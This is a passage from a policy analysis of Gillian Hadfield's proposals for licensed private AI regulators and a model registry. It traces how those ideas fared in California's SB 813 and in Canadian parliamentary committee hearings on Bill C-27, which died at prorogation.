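A regulator that invests in detecting unsafe companies deters its clients from acting unsafely. If it is paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, it then has none to catch and cannot recover its costs, however large the bounty is. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator keeps its payment, while one that does not invest misses unsafe companies and loses its payment.

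In the simulations, bounties had almost no effect. Regulators stopped investing, and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many regulators, but not all, invested in the cases where society would want more caution than companies would choose. A government regulator with equally good detection reduced risk further, but it also slowed companies down when the benefits of speed outweighed the risk. Private regulators did this much less because they stopped investing when it was unprofitable.

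The model gives only limited support to Hadfield's proposal. Bova and colleagues assigned regulators to companies, so companies cannot shop for lenient ones, and did not model collusion. They suggest that a powerful company would find it harder to capture many regulators than one, but did not test this. In the model the government pays the regulators, whereas Hadfield would have companies pay. Vigilant incentives also work only if the government can discover what the private regulators missed, which would again require considerable expertise.

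### The cost to small companies

Compulsory purchase could also favour large incumbents over the kind of open-source developer Bailey described, who has no department to deal with regulation. Suppose a private regulator charged every client $200,000 a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, and 0.002% for one with sales of $10 billion. If fees instead rose with a client's size, the regulator would earn the most from its largest clients, which would give them more influence over it.

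Hadfield expected competition among private regulators to keep their prices down. A start-up might also find it cheaper to hire a regulator with ready-made tools than to pay lawyers to interpret a vague statute. That would not help people who publish free models and earn nothing from them, unless the government exempted or subsidized them.

### From a Toronto workshop to a Californian law

On 15 April 2024 Hadfield's Schwartz Reisman Institute brought together 33 experts to discuss how to put regulatory markets into practice. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, their report concluded that governments needed clearer goals for safe AI and more technical expertise, and called for licensing systems, insurance and pilot projects. The institute had reason to favour its founding director's idea, which makes the finding about government expertise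 more telling. As a sign of progress, the institute cited the telecoms company Telus, which had worked with Armilla AI on an outside evaluation of its customer-service chatbot. This was ordinary private testing, with no licensed regulator and no outcome set by government.

The idea went further in the United States, where its supporters call the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Weil reports that Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, developed a version called "private governance", and that the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Hadfield gave the opening talk at a workshop on IVOs in Paris in February 2026, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

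California's version, Senate Bill 813, changed considerably, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. An early version would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged their property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Like Hadfield's recommendation, this version combined private oversight with some protection from liability. Legislators later dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards. According to BSA, a software industry association, amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission too and made clear that no company would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

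Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organizations can apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they can lose their status. IVOs will have to report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding that could affect their independence. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but IVOs will still have an incentive to keep their clients.

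Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405. The bill requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. BSA opposed them, arguing that separate Californian standards would add to a patchwork of rules.

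### Voluntary certification and compulsory purchase

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813, which McNerney wrote, as a "voluntary flexible framework". It differs from a regulatory market in most of the ways that matter:

| | Hadfield's regulatory market | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies hire a private body? | Yes | No |
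| Who sets the outcome? | Government | Nobody; each IVO proposes its own measures and methods |
| What can the private body do? | Impose requirements and fines | Assess risks |
| What does a company gain? | Compliance with the law | Evidence that may help in court but does not settle the case |
| What if the private body performs badly? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its designation |

A voluntary scheme mostly attracts companies that expect to do well. A careless developer can stay away, and in California it would lose little more than some helpful evidence in a lawsuit. Requiring companies to buy oversight would reach that developer. It would also guarantee private regulators enough customers to attract investors, which is a large part of Hadfield's case for it. But it would make the conflict of interest worse, because a company forced to buy oversight will want it cheap and undemanding,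 while one that volunteers wants a certificate that customers and judges will take seriously.

Other American lawmakers have tried different combinations. According to Weil, a law Connecticut passed in spring 2026 lets a state department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot programme, and certification gives companies some help in court. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed in Illinois in July requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have required the largest developers, in the version Weil described in July, to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials.

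## How the committee received the proposals, and what Canada did next

Hadfield testified to INDU by video on 29 January 2024, in a personal capacity. The official transcript, the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Evidence, Number 106* (2024), is dated 11 January because the committee suspended an emergency meeting about cellphone prices that day and resumed it on 29 January to hear witnesses on Bill C-27. The other witnesses included Bailey, two Red Cross representatives and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada.

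### Hadfield's opening statement

Bailey spoke first and warned MPs against legislating out of fear. He said existing laws applied to AI, so Canada had time to get its rules right. Hadfield disagreed. She thought large models posed a "systemic and potentially catastrophic risk", and she asked Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible and to create the registry quickly, either in AIDA or in a separate law.

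By then Hadfield had seen the amendments in the minister's letter of 28 November. She objected that the new definition of a high-impact system still concerned only harm to individuals. She also criticized moving key requirements from regulations into the statute, which would give businesses more clarity at first but make the law harder to adapt. She pointed out that AIDA had been before Parliament for well over 500 days, during which both ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out.

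Tessari L'Allié thought the amendments were flexible enough because the government could change the list of high-impact uses by regulation. He was right about the list, but Hadfield's criticism applies better to the duties that the amendments wrote into the statute, which only Parliament could change.

She told the committee that her most important point was the need for safe harbours and regulatory markets, although the brief had put systemic harm and the registry first. She added that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had argued for regulatory markets in *The Wall Street Journal* two days earlier. The idea therefore had influential support, but Schmidt had run a company that the scheme would regulate, so his endorsement was unlikely to reassure anyone worried about lenient regulators.

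### What MPs heard about regulatory markets

Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, said he was "intrigued" by safe harbours and regulatory markets. He asked Hadfield how they related to two disputes: whether to start AIDA over, and whether any legal definition of a high-impact system could last. She replied that a list of uses would not last, because general-purpose models would be used in everything. She said safe harbours would give companies some certainty while the government learned what worked. Under regulatory markets, the government could start with known problems such as discrimination, encourage companies to build tools that detect them, and approve those tools.

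Viviane Lapointe, also a Liberal, asked how a government could keep up with the technology. Hadfield gave the example of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as explain how to build a bomb. OpenAI was doing this itself, and Hadfield suggested that the government could certify independent organizations to do it instead. Bailey objected that certification would suit OpenAI and keep smaller companies out. When Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) brought up errors in facial recognition, Hadfield again described a safe harbour, in which an approved outside company might check a system's accuracy.

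In these answers, Hadfield did not explain how demanding a regulatory market would be. She had mentioned licensing private regulators in her opening statement, but she did not tell the committee that companies would have to hire one or that it could fine them. An MP who had not read the brief could easily have imagined something like the voluntary certification that California adopted in 2026. This omission probably made the idea easier to like, but it also meant that nobody asked the hard questions, such as why a company would not choose the most lenient regulator.

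The idea might have met resistance if Hadfield had explained it fully. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois complained at the same hearing that AIDA left plenty of room for industry to regulate itself, and a week later he said he had little faith in voluntary approaches. Hadfield also opposes self-regulation, but she would have had to persuade him that using a regulator paid by the companies it oversees is different from self-regulation.

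### Garon's questions about the registry

Garon asked what companies would have to report to the registry, and whether they might see it as a threat to innovation or a risk to the code they had developed. Hadfield listed much the same information as in her brief. When Garon asked who would see it, she said only governments would, and that they would treat it as commercially secret.

This dealt with the risk to trade secrets. But the larger commercial risk in Hadfield's scheme was the ban on using unregistered models. She did not mention the ban, so the committee heard about a disclosure rule but not how the government would enforce it. No other MP asked about the registry that day.

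### Independence, systemic harm and Parliament's role

Brad Vis, a Conservative, quoted the brief's advice to define high-impact systems by degree of impact. Hadfield defended this by comparing it to the law of negligence and medical malpractice, where the standard depends on how much harm someone could do in a particular situation and not everything in health care is treated as equally serious. She did not discuss the problem that courts apply such standards after someone has been hurt, whereas a company subject to AIDA would have needed to know beforehand whether its system counted as high-impact.

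Vis then asked whether the industry department was the right place to regulate AI, given that it also promotes economic development. Hadfield was more open to alternatives than she had been in November. She said that an independent office under Parliament would be good as a centre of expertise that could coordinate other regulators, but repeated her worry that an independent commission would neglect AI's benefits. When Vis pressed her on the department's double role, she did not say that the commissioner should leave the department. She said that keeping the regulator inside the ministry had seemed "perfectly fine" when the government introduced AIDA, and that Canada would now need other bodies to work on AI as well.

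Lapointe asked Hadfield to expand on systemic harm. Hadfield said that AIDA and the EU's law both treated AI much like product safety, where the concern is whether a particular company's product might hurt someone. She expected people to have personal AI agents within two to five years that would buy, sell, create products and run websites. She said a product-by-product approach would miss what happened to markets and institutions when large numbers of these agents acted at once. She wanted every existing regulator to study how AI would affect its own work, such as whether financial regulators could still keep markets liquid and reliable, or competition authorities could still prevent antitrust violations. This was one of her more practical suggestions, since the government could have asked for such studies without waiting for AIDA.

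Rick Perkins, a Conservative, opposed Hadfield's general approach most clearly. He objected to a bill that took the job of setting limits on public policy away from Parliament, "contrary to perhaps one of the witnesses", almost certainly meaning Hadfield. At the following week's hearing, he said he did not want to give the department a blank cheque and suggested that AIDA should set out a few principles, as the Canada Health Act does.

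Regulatory markets would make Perkins's problem worse in one respect, because private bodies would write many of the detailed requirements. But they could also allow a compromise in which Parliament puts the required outcomes in the statute, such as a maximum gap in error rates between groups, and leaves only the methods to others. Neither Hadfield nor Perkins raised this possibility at the hearing.

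Near the end, Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal, asked whether the bill would still work as the technology changed. Hadfield said that she would have chosen a different starting point but did not want Parliament to shelve AIDA or start over. The committee then spent the rest of the meeting on cellphone prices.

### Later witnesses

Two days later, Lapointe took up Hadfield's point about systemic harm. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*, she asked Nicolas Papernot, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, how AI would affect the reliability of financial markets. Papernot said he was not an expert on markets. He spoke instead about how hard it is to understand why a model makes a given prediction, and recommended an error-reporting system like the aerospace industry's.

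That only partly answers Hadfield's concern, because trading programs could destabilize a market even if engineers understood each one perfectly. Andrew Clement, another Toronto professor, also saw a problem with the comparison. Everybody knows when a plane crashes, he said, but the damage from a faulty digital system is spread out and hard to analyse.

Hadfield's ideas fared better at the hearing of 5 February, although only one was attributed to her. In the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Evidence, Number 108* (2024), Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, asked the committee to extend AIDA's definition of harm to include harm to groups and damage such as harm to democracy. This would have filled a gap in Hadfield's brief, which did not propose changing the definition. Perkins said he looked forward to seeing Cofone's proposed wording, which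 was the closest any MP came to offering to act on arguments about wider harms.

Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, called for a registry at the same hearing. He wanted it to apply as soon as AIDA passed, without waiting for the full regulations. His version asked more of developers than Hadfield's did:

| | Hadfield's registry | Bengio's registry |
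|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Around GPT-4's capabilities, with no number given | 10²⁶ operations at first, to match the United States |
| When to register | Before deployment | Before training is complete |
| What to report | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Safety and security measures, safety assessments |
| Must developers show that the model is safe? | No | Yes |
| What might follow | Possibly licensing, later | Permits to continue developing and deploying models |

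The transcript gives Bengio's threshold as "1026 operations per second", which must be an error, because the American rule he was referring to counted total operations in training.

Garon compared Bengio's proposal to the approval of new drugs, where the manufacturer has to show that a product is safe before selling it, and Bengio agreed with the comparison. He was asking for something much closer to licensing than Hadfield was, and an MP who supported her registry would not necessarily have supported his proposal. Hadfield was also a member of the government's advisory council on AI, which Bengio co-chaired. Still, his support meant that registration had a prominent advocate besides her.

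Van Bynen brought up Hadfield's work at this hearing too. He asked Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI research strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), about *Regulatory Transformation in the Age of AI*, a policy brief that CIFAR had published in November 2023. He summarized the brief as warning that efforts to regulate AI would fail if they ignored how AI was changing regulation itself. Strome said that Hadfield had written it with colleagues and that its main point was the need for flexibility. Asked how it could inform AIDA, she suggested bringing experts from different sectors together and learning from the ways companies complied. She did not mention regulatory markets or the registry, so her account of Hadfield's argument was much vaguer than the one Hadfield had given the committee herself.

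Vis came closer to the idea of regulatory markets, though he did not use the term. He doubted that the government could oversee AI when, as he put it, it could not even manage its own pay systems. After Strome suggested bringing in outside experts, he asked whether she meant a "hybrid model" in which private actors would work with officials to monitor and regulate AI. Strome meant carefully vetted individual experts. Bengio added that companies and non-profits were already developing ways to tell which AI systems were dangerous, and that working with non-governmental organizations would be much faster than waiting for the government to build its own expertise. That is also one of Hadfield's main reasons for wanting private regulators, but Bengio did not propose licensing these organizations or requiring companies to hire them.

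### Clause-by-clause review

The committee finished hearing witnesses on 14 February 2024 and began clause-by-clause review on 8 April, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. The article counted 69 witnesses over 31 meetings. Harm from AI, including collective harm, came up in 65% of the meetings, more than any other issue the article tracked. MPs had therefore heard a good deal about Hadfield's general concern, from her and others.

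The committee never got to act on Hadfield's proposals, because its review started with the privacy law in Part 1 of the bill and AIDA was in Part 3. The first amendment passed by six votes to five, after which the chair, Joël Lightbound, congratulated members on finishing the first of 156 amendments to clause 2, which contained the new privacy law, according to openparliament.ca. On 29 May the committee was considering CPC-9, a Conservative amendment to that clause. It then put the bill aside for the summer and was still on CPC-9 when it met on 23 September.

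The main obstacle was the proposed privacy tribunal, which would have heard appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and imposed penalties. Opposition parties thought it would delay enforcement and weaken the commissioner. The governing Liberals cast five of the eleven votes in a recorded vote on 23 September, according to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024), so they needed support from at least one other party.

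On the same day, Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, acknowledged "a bit of an impasse" and proposed a break of a few weeks for negotiations. The committee agreed to study credit card practices in the meantime and return to the bill on 21 October. On 21 November it confirmed that the review would stay paused until at least February 2025. Mondaq reports that the committee had considered 11 amendments by then. Masse put the total at more than 240.

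The committee therefore never reached AIDA's clauses, and never debated or voted on an amendment to create a registry or a regulatory market. AIDA was the last part of the bill, which stalled in its first part over a tribunal unrelated to Hadfield's proposals.

### The attempt to split the bill

On 10 December 2024 Masse asked the House of Commons to let the committee divide the bill in two, with the privacy law and the tribunal in one half and AIDA in the other. He accused the Liberals of filibustering their own bill for two meetings because they did not know what to do about the tribunal, and of never producing further amendments the minister had promised (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2024). Kevin Lamoureux replied for the government that opposition members had also filibustered. He opposed the split because it could prevent one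 half from passing.

He may have been right about AIDA, which on its own would have lost the protection of being tied to a more popular privacy law. Masse wanted the split mainly to save the privacy law, and he read out a list of organizations, including the Canadian section of Amnesty International and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, that had asked the government to send AIDA back for consultation and redrafting. Hadfield had asked MPs not to start again, but a redraft might have given her ideas a better chance than a committee working through hundreds of amendments.

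The parties had not agreed on splitting the bill when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 (Gowling WLG, 2025). Prorogation ends a session of Parliament along with any government bill that has not yet passed, so Bill C-27 died before the committee had examined AIDA clause by clause.

### After the bill

The government had already created one new body that did not depend on AIDA, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. In December 2024, Lamoureux told the House about its launch and said it would improve the country's capacity to deal with AI risks. An institute can study models that developers choose to share or have already released, but it does not give officials the legal right to know about other models, which Hadfield wanted a registry to provide.

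Gowling WLG expected the government to handle AI and privacy separately after C-27, because many people thought that combining them had slowed both down. Privacy came first. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister of AI and digital innovation, hinted that the government would introduce privacy and data legislation that fall, The Hill Times reported. Masse had urged the minister of the day in 2022 to split the bill and deal with privacy first. The next bill in line was therefore not an AI law to which Parliament could readily add Hadfield's registry or licensed private regulators.
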